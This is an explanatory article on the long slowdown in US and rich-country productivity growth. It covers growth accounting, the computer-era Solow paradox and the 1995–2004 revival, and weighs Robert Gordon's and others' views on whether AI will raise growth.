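# Will AI end the productivity slowdown or repeat the computer paradox?

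## What productivity growth is and when it slowed

Productivity is the amount an economy produces relative to the work, equipment and other inputs it uses. When it grows, people can have more goods and services without working longer hours, or the same goods and services with more free time. Over decades, this growth accounts for most of the rise in living standards. Productivity in the United States and other rich countries has grown slowly for most of the time since the early 1970s. American productivity growth recovered for about ten years around 2000, when businesses were adopting computers and the internet, then fell back. Economists disagree widely about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will bring a larger and longer recovery.

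### Output per hour

The simplest measure is labour productivity, which is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates it every quarter, most prominently for the "nonfarm business sector". To measure output, BLS starts with gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the country produces, and subtracts the output of farms, government, nonprofit organisations and households. That leaves about 76% of GDP, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). To measure hours, it relies mainly on a monthly survey of employers, subtracts paid leave, and adds estimates for off-the-clock work and for the self-employed.

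Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so it can rise in a recession if hours fall faster than output. In the severe recession of 2009, output fell by 3.9% and hours worked fell by 7.2%, so output per hour rose by 3.6% (BLS, *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019*). By 2011, productivity growth had dropped to zero. In *A New Interpretation of U.S. Productivity Growth Dynamics, 1950-2023*, Gordon and Sayed (2024) attribute much of the weak growth of the 2010s to firms gradually rehiring after the recession's layoffs. A single year's growth is therefore poor evidence about technology, and economists usually compare averages over a decade or longer.

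### Capital deepening and total factor productivity

A warehouse that buys more forklifts for each worker will move more pallets per hour. Economists call this capital deepening, a rise in equipment, software and other capital per hour worked. If the warehouse instead rearranges its shelves and moves more pallets with the same forklifts and hours, the gain counts as growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain.

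Growth accounting is the standard way to separate the two. It assumes that output depends on capital and hours as follows:

Y = A × K^α × H^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, H is hours worked and A is the level of TFP. The exponent α is capital's share of income, often about a third in textbook examples. It serves as the weight on capital because, if firms pay for capital roughly what it adds to output, its share of income measures how strongly output responds to it. Dividing both sides by H gives Y/H = A × (K/H)^α. In growth rates, this becomes:

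growth of output per hour = capital's share × growth of capital per hour + TFP growth

Suppose capital's share is one third, capital per hour grows by 3% a year and TFP grows by 1%. Capital deepening then contributes one percentage point (a third of 3%), TFP contributes another, and output per hour grows by 2% a year. To reach 3% through investment alone, the economy would have to double the growth of capital per hour to 6% a year and keep it there. One extra percentage point of TFP growth would have the same effect with no extra investment. In practice the two are linked, because better technology makes new equipment worth buying and so tends to raise investment.

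AI can raise output per hour through either capital or total factor productivity (TFP). Chips, data centres and software are capital, so heavy investment in them can raise output per hour even if no firm has found a better way of working. TFP rises when firms get more out of the labour and capital they already have.

Fuller accounts add a third term for labour quality, meaning the education and experience of the workforce. The two-term version leaves this inside TFP.

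TFP also can't be observed directly. Statisticians calculate it as a remainder, so any error in measuring output, labour or capital ends up in it (Congressional Research Service, *Productivity Growth*, 2025). For example, if free video calls replace paid long-distance calls, measured output may fall even though people are no worse off. The remainder also includes changes that have little to do with invention, such as workers moving from less efficient firms to more efficient ones. Economists often treat TFP as a measure of technological progress, which is reasonable over long periods but risky over short ones.

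### The American record since 1948

The BLS publishes yearly productivity growth rates for nonfarm business from 1948 to 2019 in a single series. Simple averages of these rates show four distinct periods.

| Years | Average growth of output per hour | Slowest and fastest year |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–73 | 2.8% | −0.6% (1956), 6.7% (1950) |
| 1974–95 | 1.5% | −1.6% (1974), 4.5% (1992) |
| 1996–2004 | 3.1% | 1.9% (1997), 4.3% (2002) |
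| 2005–19 | 1.4% | 0.0% (2011), 3.6% (2009) |

Economists call the fall in productivity growth after 1973, which resumed after 2004, the productivity slowdown. Output per hour doubles in about 25 years at the postwar rate, but takes nearly 50 at the rate of either slow period. In 1987, during the first slow period, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

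The average for 2005–19 overstates typical growth because it includes the jump that came with the layoffs of 2009 and another strong year in 2010. Without those two years, the average is 1.1%.

The economist John Fernald, whose productivity database many researchers use, ran statistical tests that placed the breaks in the productivity trend at 1973, 1995 and 2003. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, adopted those dates in tables that also run back to 1890. Output per hour grew by 1.7% a year in 1890–1918, 2.7% in 1919–29 and 1.8% in 1930–47. In these figures, 2004–16 was the slowest period in more than a century, at 1.4% a year, though not by a wide margin. Productivity grew unusually fast in the quarter-century after the Second World War, and some of the disappointment since 1973 comes from treating that pace as normal.

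The Federal Reserve tables also use Fernald's data to split growth into the parts described above. His data cover the whole business sector, including farms, and measure output partly from income records, so his totals differ somewhat from the BLS averages.

| Years | Output per hour, % a year | From TFP | From capital deepening | From labour quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
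| 1974–95 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1996–2003 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2004–16 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Around nine tenths of the first slowdown came from slower TFP growth. Capital deepening slowed by only a quarter of a point, and labour quality improved slightly faster than before. In the revival after 1995, TFP growth recovered most of what it had lost, and heavy investment by firms added about half a point. When the revival ended, TFP growth and investment both weakened, with TFP accounting for about two thirds of the second slowdown and investment for the rest.

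An explanation of the slowdown therefore has to account mainly for the fall in TFP growth, the component economists understand least. A large AI investment boom could help, but it could not by itself restore the growth of 1948–73, when TFP supplied almost two thirds of the total.

### Why published figures differ

Other sources give different figures for productivity growth, sometimes different enough to change the conclusions, partly because they cover different sectors. Gordon and Sayed note that productivity always grows faster in business than in the whole economy, because measured productivity in government and nonprofits rises slowly. Manufacturing differs even more. In its 2026 release, the BLS estimated that manufacturing productivity grew just 0.1% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% for nonfarm business as a whole.

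End dates matter at least as much. Rogelberg's *Fortune* article, *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (2026), gives growth of 2.9% for 1948–73 and 1.1% "after 1973". The yearly BLS rates do average 1.1% from 1974 to 1981, but they average 1.5% from 1974 to 1995. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, compares 2.3% for 1947–2007 with 1.6% since. The first span contains two fast periods and a slow one, so the average hides the 1970s slowdown. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reports 2.2% for 1950–99 and 2.0% for 2000–24. Because the dividing line falls in the middle of the computer boom, a reader who saw only that pair might conclude that growth had barely changed.

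Agencies also revise their data. In 2020 the BLS estimated that productivity grew 1.4% a year over the 2007–19 business cycle, and it now estimates 1.5%.

The slowdown is not just a result of how the figures are presented. In every series that separates the boom years from the years on either side, growth falls by well over a percentage point after 1973 and by more after the early 2000s. Gordon and Sayed, using Fernald's data, put business-sector growth in 2010–19 at 1.1% a year, the slowest of any decade since their records begin in 1889. The previous low was 1.7%, in the 1980s. But a difference of a tenth or two of a percentage point between published figures usually means nothing, and later arguments about AI sometimes depend on differences of that size.

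### The slowdown outside the United States

All the major advanced economies have had declines in productivity growth similar to the American one since 2004, according to the Hamilton Project paper *The slowdown in productivity growth and policies that can restore it* (2020). The Congressional Research Service cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that a worldwide fall in TFP growth accounts for more than half of the decline in economic growth this century. The revival of 1996–2004, however, was largely American. Most other advanced economies had access to the same computers and internet but did not speed up in the same way, which is an early hint that having a technology does not guarantee gains from it.

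### What one percentage point is worth

A fall from 2.1% to 1.1% a year sounds modest. The first of those rates is the BLS average for 1947 to 2019, and the second is Gordon and Sayed's figure for the 2010s. Take a worker who produces $100 of output in an hour today. After ten years of growth at 1.1% the figure would be about $112, and at 2.1% about $123. Few people would notice the gap. After thirty years:

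- at 1.1% a year, 100 × 1.011^30 ≈ $139 an hour
- at 2.1% a year, 100 × 1.021^30 ≈ $187 an hour

The faster-growing economy is producing about a third more from every hour of work, and that gain can go toward wages, pensions, health care or shorter working weeks. This is why economists argue over whether AI will add a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth or a whole point, and why a lasting gain matters more than a temporary jump.

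### Four positions on AI

Much of the argument starts from the idea of a general-purpose technology, which spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in many industries. Steam power, electricity and the personal computer are the usual examples. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) argues that AI looks increasingly likely to join them. Barr adds that AI may also be an "invention in the method of invention", a tool that makes research more productive, as the microscope did.

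People who expect AI to change the economy quickly often speak of a "takeoff", which can mean two things. A capability takeoff is a rapid rise in what AI systems can do, driven by AI doing AI research. An economic takeoff is a rapid rise in economic growth because of AI.

Economists can expect AI to advance quickly without expecting it to raise growth much, and they disagree more about its economic effects than about how capable it will become. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary from August 2026, describes a survey by Karger and colleagues in which economists forecast growth under several scenarios for AI progress. Disagreement about how capable AI would become explained almost none of the variation in their forecasts of growth in 2030. Disagreement about what a given level of capability would do to the economy explained about 16%, some fifty times as much, though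 most of the variation remained unexplained.

Four positions recur in the debate:

- Growth stays slow, because digital technologies, AI included, change less of economic life than electricity and the combustion engine did.
- The gains are coming but delayed, because firms must first redesign their work, retrain their staff and build new systems around the technology.
- Unautomated work keeps the gains small, because the tasks AI cannot do limit total output however cheap the other tasks become.
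- AI can speed growth far beyond past rates, because it could automate research as well as production; forecasters call growth of 30% a year or more "explosive", and at that pace an economy doubles in under three years.

Some of these views are compatible. In the speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, Musalem (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses both delay and slow-moving sectors to explain why large gains in particular firms and occupations may not yet add up to faster national growth. He nonetheless describes himself as an optimist about AI and productivity.

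## Computers and productivity, 1973 to 2019

In 1987 Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a sentence that economists still quote: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." It appeared in *We'd Better Watch Out*, his *New York Times* review of *Manufacturing Matters*, by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing and that American industry had failed to take advantage of it. They said they did not need to show any break in productivity growth, because the results would depend on how well firms used the technology. Solow called this a cop-out. He wrote that everyone felt they had lived through a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including in Japan.

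Solow did not explain the paradox. Over the next decade other economists proposed many explanations, and Jack Triplett of the Brookings Institution assessed seven of them in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1998). Triplett pointed out that the paradox combines two questions: why heavy spending on computers did not add more to growth, and whether computers would reverse the slowdown that began in 1973. A good answer to the first may not answer the second.

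### Too few computers to matter

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, argued in 1994 that the computer paradox came from unrealistic expectations. Growth accounting weights each input's growth by its share of income, so an input with a small share adds little to overall growth even when it grows quickly. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel 2000) reports that in the first half of the 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year, but hardware earned only 1.4% of business income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth.

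That share looks low given how common computers were, but they lose value so quickly that firms never build up a large stock of them. A business that owned a personal computer in 1997 needed it to earn about 68% of its value that year: 30% for depreciation, 34% for the fall in computer prices and 4% as an ordinary return. Each dollar of hardware therefore earned a lot, but hardware made up only about 2% of the capital stock. When Oliner and Sichel assumed that computers earned unusually high returns, their estimate of computers' contribution rose only from about 0.2 points to 0.3 or 0.4.

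The argument answers Triplett's first question well. It also suggests that computers were in the productivity statistics all along. Oliner and Sichel define information technology (IT) as hardware, software and communications equipment. They estimate that growth in IT capital per hour contributed just under half a percentage point, or close to a third, of the roughly 1.5% annual growth in output per hour between 1974 and 1995.

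The slowdown after 1973 was mostly a fall in total factor productivity (TFP) growth, which the size of the computer stock cannot explain. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford and Oxford, made this objection in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Oliner and Sichel concede the point and do not try to explain the slowdown.

### Output that statisticians missed

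The economist Zvi Griliches noticed that over 70% of private American investment in computers went to wholesale and retail trade, finance, insurance, real estate and other services. Statisticians have trouble defining output in some of these industries, so productivity gains there could go unrecorded.

Cash machines show how hard it is to measure the gains from computers. Triplett cites research finding that a cash-machine transaction cost a bank about half as much as one with a teller, but that customers made about twice as many transactions to move the same amount of money, so the bank saved little. Most of the gain was convenience for customers, which GDP did not count because banks usually did not charge for it.

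Triplett concluded that poor measurement may have hidden some of what computers contributed but could not explain the slowdown. Bad measurement does not always understate growth. When researchers rebuilt the output figures for banking, they did not find faster growth. More importantly, a constant error lowers measured growth equally in every period, so it cannot produce a slowdown. For that, the errors would have had to grow after 1973, or the badly measured industries would have had to become a much larger part of the economy. Triplett found little evidence that the errors had grown, and the shift to services was too small. Both changes would also have been gradual, whereas the slowdown was abrupt.

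He also questioned the impression that innovation was unusually fast. Productivity growth depends on new products as a proportion of existing ones, so an economy needs more of them every year to keep the rate steady. The average American grocery store stocked 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. Stores added more products after 1972 than between 1948 and 1972, but the range only doubled, compared with a fourfold increase in the earlier period.

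### Money badly spent

Perhaps firms wasted much of the money. Triplett quotes a 1998 newspaper report that companies abandoned 42% of their IT projects before completion, and mentions a failed system at the US tax agency that cost more than $3 billion. Frequent software upgrades also forced employees to relearn tasks they already knew, and few firms recorded the time this took. If waste was the problem, firms might learn to use computers better, or they might discover that they had bought too many. Triplett thought that research had not got much further than the office cartoon *Dilbert*, which had joked that waiting for web pages to load cancelled out the productivity gains of the information age.

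In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994, when national productivity growth was still poor. Over one-year periods, firms that bought more computers gained about as much output as the machines cost them. Over periods of five to seven years, the gains were up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt inferred that firms got the full benefit of computers only after making other changes, such as redesigning jobs and retraining staff.

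*Beyond Computation* (2000) describes a manufacturer of medical products that bought flexible, computer-controlled machines. Its workers kept using them for long production runs, as they had used the old ones, and the results were disappointing. The managers then moved the equipment to a new site and picked young employees who did not know the old routines. Productivity rose so much that the managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. In the article's wider sample, firms that combined IT with decentralised decision-making were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off than if they had done nothing.

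Well-run firms may be more likely both to buy computers and to reorganise, so some of this gap probably reflects good management. Large firms are also not typical. Still, the pattern over time is hard to reconcile with the view that computers were mostly waste, and it fits the idea that their benefits take time to appear.

### The comparison with electric motors

David had proposed that idea in 1990, in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, using the history of electricity in American factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a system of shafts and belts, and every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers moved to separate electric motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. Many stopped halfway for years, using one motor to drive a group of machines through the old shafts and belts, which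 added equipment without changing the factory's layout. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and design buildings around the flow of materials only once each machine had its own motor.

By David's dates, the productivity gains from electrification came roughly four decades after Edison's first central power stations opened in 1881. Electric motors supplied less than 0.5% of mechanical power in manufacturing at the end of the 1880s, about 5% in 1899, 11% in 1904, and more than half only in the 1920s. TFP growth in manufacturing surged between 1919 and 1929, and David found that the surge was strongly associated with the spread of motors on individual machines.

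He also showed algebraically that a cost-saving technology's effect on TFP growth peaks only after at least half of production has adopted it. Computers supplied about 14% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1990, up from under 1% in 1979. On this measure, computers at the time of Solow's remark were at about the stage that factory electrification had reached in the early 1900s, so it was too soon to be disappointed by their effect on productivity.

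Triplett disputed the comparison with electricity because computers became cheap so much faster. By his figures, the price of computing power fell more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, or at least 15% a year, and the price of electricity never fell nearly as fast. He argued that businesses therefore found uses for the two technologies in a different order. Electricity was at first too expensive to replace water power in existing mills, so its early uses were new ones, such as factories far from a river. Computers quickly replaced older calculating machines, and businesses put them to their most valuable uses first. As prices kept falling, the remaining uses were worth less and less. If he was right, computers would not bring a large delayed gain in productivity.

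David replied that processor speed overstates what users get, because larger programs absorb much of it. He cited an estimate by Sichel that the price of computer services, including both hardware and software, fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993. Electricity prices fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. He also argued that the pace of electrification had depended more on the cost of reorganising factories than on the price of power. The reply weakens Triplett's objection considerably, though it does not show that large gains from computers were still to come. David warned against using the parallel with electricity to predict whether or when a surge would arrive.

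### The revival of 1995–2004

Productivity growth did surge, but almost nobody noticed at first. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) reconstructs what economists knew at the time. In February 1997 the BLS reported that productivity had grown by 1.0% a year since 1991, and the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for Congress, expected 1.2% a year for the next decade. The BLS first estimated growth in 1996 at 0.8%, raised its estimate to 1.9% a year later, and had raised it to 2.7% by 2007. By January 2001 the Budget Office had more than doubled its ten-year forecast, to 2.7% a year. Changes in method, notably a 1999 decision to count software as investment, also helped to reveal the role of IT.

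Oliner and Sichel broke down the acceleration in productivity between the first and second halves of the 1990s by source. They measured the contribution of using IT through growth in IT capital per hour worked, and the contribution of making it through TFP growth in the computer and chip industries, which they inferred from prices. If chip prices collapse while the costs of labour and materials do not, chip makers must be getting far more out of each input, or they would go bankrupt. They estimated in this way that TFP in chip-making grew by 45% a year in 1996–99, about twice its earlier rate.

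| Source of the acceleration, 1991–95 to 1996–99 | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Use of IT (more IT capital per hour) | 0.46 |
| Making computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| Making other chips | 0.11 |
| TFP growth in all other industries | 0.32 |
| Other capital per hour | 0.04 |
| Labour quality | −0.13 |
| Total (rounded) | 1.05 |

Oliner and Sichel attribute about two thirds of the acceleration to the factors in the first two rows combined. Counting all chips raises that share to almost four fifths. Making computers and chips accounted for over a third of the acceleration, although the two industries produced only around 2% of business output.

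The figure for the use of IT is uncertain because it depends heavily on assumptions. Oliner and Sichel assumed that computers earned the same net return as other capital and calculated the contribution from that, without observing what computers did for the firms that bought them. A wasted computer therefore counts as much as a useful one. They estimated that computer hardware contributed 0.58 percentage points to annual output growth in 1996–98, while Karl Whelan, also at the Federal Reserve, estimated 0.82. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) found 0.36, partly because they counted housing services as output and assumed that new equipment took a year to become useful. Michael Kiley, another Federal Reserve economist, subtracted the cost of the disruption that new computers caused and got a contribution of −0.27 points for 1985–98.

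Economists also disagreed about whether industries that only used computers had become any more productive. Jorgenson and Stiroh traced the TFP gains largely to the industries that made IT, and found that finance and other services, which used it heavily, still lagged. Gordon at first attributed the whole improvement in the underlying trend to computer manufacturing, but revised data left some room for other causes.

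Stiroh (2001), in *Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?*, compared growth in output per full-time worker in 1987–95 and 1995–99 for 61 industries. Growth sped up in 38 of them. The largest gain, 2.5 percentage points a year, was in durable goods manufacturing, which includes computers. But growth also rose by 2.1 points in retail, 1.0 in wholesale trade, and smaller amounts in services and finance. Industries in which IT made up a large part of the capital stock grew about one point a year faster than the others. Industries that used little IT hardly sped up.

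This is better evidence that using computers mattered, because it does not assume that it did. It is still a correlation, and firms might have bought computers because they expected to grow. Stiroh thought this unlikely, because such firms should also have bought more of everything else, yet only IT investment consistently predicted later gains. A purely cyclical boom could explain the pattern only if it happened to favour the heaviest computer users.

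Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2005), in *Productivity, Volume 3*, found that industries making IT or using it intensively produced about 30% of American GDP but contributed half of the acceleration in economic growth. The relative size of IT-making industries also helped explain why other large rich countries benefited so unequally from the same technology.

Productivity kept growing quickly after the dot-com crash of 2000, even though IT investment contributed less to it. Susanto Basu and John Fernald proposed an explanation in *Information and Communications Technology as a General Purpose Technology*, using industry data for 1987 to 2004. Total factor productivity growth rose more in the 2000s in industries that had invested heavily in IT during the 1990s, while industries that increased their use of IT in the 2000s did worse at first. One would expect this if firms first bear the cost of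 reorganising and benefit afterwards, an idea that economists later formalised as the productivity J-curve.

### The fade after 2004

In 2007, Jorgenson and colleagues forecast productivity growth of about 2.5% a year for the next decade and saw little evidence of a return to the slower rates of the 1970s and 1980s. Productivity growth in nonfarm business averaged 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, the same as in 1974–95.

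Fernald's *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2014) ruled out the 2008 financial crisis as the original cause of the slowdown, because productivity growth had slowed several years earlier. His industry and state data also did not support the theory that the bubbles in housing and finance were responsible. The slowdown was concentrated in industries that made IT or used it intensively, the same ones that had led the revival. Fernald concluded that the years around 2000 were exceptional and that growth had returned to normal once firms had collected the main gains from computers and the internet.

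In *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Brendan Price asked whether the gains had been as widespread as economists believed. They compared several hundred manufacturing industries by the share of their investment that went to computers. Leaving out the industries that made computers, they found at most limited evidence that productivity grew faster in industries that invested heavily in computers, and none after the late 1990s. Where output per hour did grow faster in the heavily investing industries, it was because employment fell even more than output.

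If computers had made these industries much more efficient, their costs and prices should have fallen and their sales should have grown. Instead, their output shrank relative to the rest of manufacturing. Competition from imports could have contributed, since a factory can become more efficient and still lose customers. The study also covers only manufacturing, while most computers went to shops, banks and other services, so it does not contradict the gains that Stiroh found in retail and wholesale trade. But Cohen and Zysman had expected the computer revolution to happen in factories, and Acemoglu and his co-authors found little evidence of it there outside the computer industry.

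### One episode, two readings

Both sides of the AI debate use this history. Those who expect AI's gains to come late point to the years before 1995, when many economists gave up on computers shortly before they raised productivity growth. Those who expect little from AI point to the years after 2004, when productivity growth slowed again even as computers, phones and software kept improving.

Weak national figures do not prove that a technology has failed. In February 1997 the official productivity numbers still looked dismal, although growth had revived a year earlier. But a technology that never raises productivity would produce the same weak figures. Early evidence from individual firms was more informative. In 1996, before the national data showed any improvement, Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported high returns to computers in large companies.

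Reorganisation also cannot explain the whole revival. More than a third of the acceleration that Oliner and Sichel measured came from productivity gains in making computers and chips, which did not require customers to redesign their work. A similar revival from AI would need either comparable improvements in making AI equipment or larger gains among the firms that use AI.

The productivity gains from computers lasted even though growth slowed after 2004. Nine years of growth at 3.1% instead of the earlier 1.5% left output per hour about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been. Poor growth before 1995 and after 2004 is also weak evidence that computers were useless, because no one knows how much slower growth would have been without them. Griliches made a similar point about the earlier period, calling the slowdown a problem "but not a computer problem".

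It is harder to judge how long a second revival would last. Computers produced about nine years of fast growth, but a single case is not enough to tell whether that is typical of such technologies. Forecasters who extended the recent trend were too pessimistic in 1997 and too optimistic in 2007.

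## Robert Gordon's case that growth will stay slow

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks Americans should expect growth to stay as slow as it was after 2004. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed life more than any since, and that the computer boom only briefly interrupted the slowdown that followed them. He thinks new ideas now add less to output per hour, partly because important ones take more research to find. He does not think inventors have run out of ideas. The number of patents issued in the United States rose by 28% between 2006 and 2016, faster than in the decade before.

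In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, Gordon (2018) begins by noting that growth is recent. Income per person in Britain rose by about 0.2% a year between 1270 and 1700. Growth sped up gradually from about 1750, and American growth later peaked and slowed in two steps. Gordon's figures cover the whole economy and measure growth between years with similar unemployment.

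| Growth, % a year | 1920–70 | 1970–2006 | 2006–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 3.71 | 3.17 | 1.35 |
| Output per hour | 2.82 | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| Output per person | 2.46 | 1.75 | 0.35 |

### Inventions that can happen only once

Gordon credits the fast growth of 1920–70 to what he calls the Great Inventions: electricity and everything that runs on it, the internal combustion engine, running water and sewers, modern chemicals and medicines, and the telephone, radio and television. Many of the changes they brought could happen only once. Americans moved from farms to cities. Central heating and air conditioning kept indoor temperatures even all year. Travel went from the speed of horses and sailing ships in 1820 to that of the Boeing 707 in 1958, and airliners today fly no faster.

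Western Europe and the richer East Asian economies adopted these inventions later, because of war and depression, and grew faster than the United States from 1950 to 1970. Their growth slowed in each later period that Gordon measures. By 2006–16 output per hour was growing by 0.6% a year in Western Europe and 1.5% in East Asia. Gordon thinks a slowdown shared by so many countries makes it more plausible that innovation itself has weakened. That is reasonable, but these countries were also catching up with the United States, and catch-up growth slows as the gap closes even if innovation does not.

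Gordon likes to offer his audiences a choice, which the Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers* retells. They can keep everything invented before 2002, including their laptops and indoor toilets, or keep everything invented since but give up running water. People laugh because the answer is obvious. But the choice compares the inventions of all earlier history with those of about ten years. It also depends on what people value at home, and Gordon stresses that GDP missed much of what households gained from clean water and electric light. The old inventions could have mattered far more to daily life without raising output per hour by a similar margin. The effects of electric motors and trucks on factories and freight are stronger evidence for his case about productivity.

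### A single decade of digital gains

Gordon sees the digital revolution mainly as a change in how offices work. Secretaries stopped retyping drafts, spreadsheets replaced mechanical calculators, and parts departments swapped their paper catalogues for searchable ones. Most of this was over by 2006, and by then Google, Amazon and Wikipedia had roughly their present form. He dates the resulting productivity boom to 1996–2006.

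The Great Inventions brought fifty years of fast growth, while computers brought ten years. Gordon thinks this is because computers affected a narrower part of life. They transformed offices in every industry but did much less for construction, mining, transport, education or health care.

Economists who expect AI's gains to come late usually cite electrification. In 2026 the economist Paul Krugman argued that the early end of the computer boom deserves equal weight. However, Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago has pointed out that the gains from electricity and the combustion engine came in several waves, so another computer boom is possible. Gordon admits that economists do not fully understand why the American gains were concentrated in a single decade. Without that explanation, it is hard to be sure that computers will bring no further gains.

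### Did statisticians miss the gains?

Digital gains may have continued after 2004 without showing up in official figures. Smartphone maps, social networks and online video cost their users little or nothing, so GDP includes little of their benefit. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2016) calculated how large the unrecorded benefit would have to be to explain the slowdown.

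Growth in output per hour for the whole economy was 0.324 percentage points a quarter lower after 2004 than in 1995–2004. Over the 43 quarters to the autumn of 2015, that compounds to:

1.00324^43 ≈ 1.15

Without the slowdown, GDP in 2015 would have been about 15% higher, a difference of $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 for every American. By 2017 the gap had reached $3 trillion, according to Syverson in Chicago Booth Review. If the slowdown were only a measurement error, the average American in 2015 would have been getting $8,400 a year in uncounted benefits that did not exist in 2004, because a constant error would not make growth appear to slow.

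Syverson then gathered estimates of what internet access was worth to people beyond what they paid for it. Most of them, updated to 2015, came to between $17 billion and $132 billion. The largest came from a method by Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow that puts a price on the time people spend online:

- Income after tax averaged $42,100 a person. Syverson added $86,300 for leisure, by valuing 10.8 free hours a day at the average after-tax wage.
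- Goolsbee and Klenow's highest estimate put the benefit of the internet at 3% of this combined total, or about $3,850 a person.
- Syverson applied that to the 80% of people with broadband at home and subtracted the same sum for 2004, when about 12% had it. This left $842 billion of new benefit.

Even with a retired person's spare time valued at the average worker's wage, this figure is less than a third of the missing $2.7 trillion.

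If productivity statistics were missing growth from free digital services, the measured slowdown should be larger in countries that use or make more digital technology. Syverson found a slowdown in 29 of 30 countries, but its size was unrelated to how many households had broadband or how large the digital industries were.

Gordon adds that statisticians have always missed much of what new products do for consumers. They also undercounted the benefits of refrigerators, washing machines and the conquest of infectious disease, so a full count would probably make 1920–70 look even better by comparison. He also cites work by David Byrne and colleagues, who found that official prices for computer equipment fell too slowly, which understates growth. The error mattered less after 2004 because the United States made less of this equipment, so correcting it makes the slowdown about 0.3 percentage points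 a year larger.

Unmeasured benefits may still explain part of the slowdown. Syverson's upper figure is roughly 0.4 percentage points of growth a year, which is large in a debate over tenths of a point, but it leaves most of the slowdown unexplained.

### The headwinds

Gordon also expects several trends unrelated to technology to hold growth down. *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon, 2012) lists six "headwinds": demography, education, inequality, globalisation, energy and the environment, and household and government debt. He thought these could cut long-run growth to half or less of the 1.9% a year that the US averaged from 1860 to 2007. For the bottom 99% of earners, consumption per person might grow by less than 0.5% a year for decades.

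Of the headwinds Gordon has quantified, education has the clearest link to productivity. Average schooling rose from 7.6 years in 1915 to 12.5 in 1980, but had reached only 14.0 by 2016. Once nearly everyone finishes high school, a country cannot repeat that gain. Gordon cites estimates that rising education added 0.41 percentage points a year to growth in 1960–80 and 0.26 in 1980–2005, and a forecast that it would add only 0.10 in 2014–24. But growth in output per hour fell by almost two points between 1920–70 and 2006–16, and Gordon agrees that education explains only a small part of that drop.

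Ageing mostly affects the number of hours worked. The American labour force grew by 1.7% a year in 1970–2006 and by 0.5% in the following decade, and the Census Bureau projected that the population aged 18 to 64 would grow by less than 0.4% a year. This takes more than a percentage point off GDP growth. Ageing may also slow productivity growth a little, since firms with fewer new workers buy less new equipment.

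Inequality determines who receives the gains from growth. Between 1970 and 2014, average pre-tax income per adult grew by 1.3% a year, but by 0.8% for the bottom 90%. Gordon also believes that student debt, which roughly quadrupled between 2003 and 2017 to $1.34 trillion, makes it harder for graduates to raise money for new businesses.

The headwinds therefore explain why GDP and ordinary incomes would grow slowly better than they explain why output per hour would. Someone could accept all of them and still expect AI to speed up productivity growth, so the disagreement about AI is about Gordon's view of technology.

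### Why Gordon expects little from AI

In 2018 Gordon examined four technologies that he thought could raise productivity over the next 25 years: AI, robots, driverless vehicles and 3-D printing. He expected all of them to have gradual effects. He argued that AI had already been replacing workers for at least two decades, in phone systems that recognised callers' speech and websites that suggested books or did the work of travel agents. Software was searching for legal precedents and helping radiologists read scans. Productivity had grown slowly over the same period. In a McKinsey survey he cites, corporate leaders estimated that big data and advanced analytics had changed their revenue or costs by less than 1%.

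Gordon was also unimpressed by machines that do physical work. At a 2015 competition sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency, robots had to climb steps, turn a valve and use a power drill. The winning robot took 45 minutes to do what a person could have done in ten at most. He argued that driverless vans would still need someone to carry parcels to the door.

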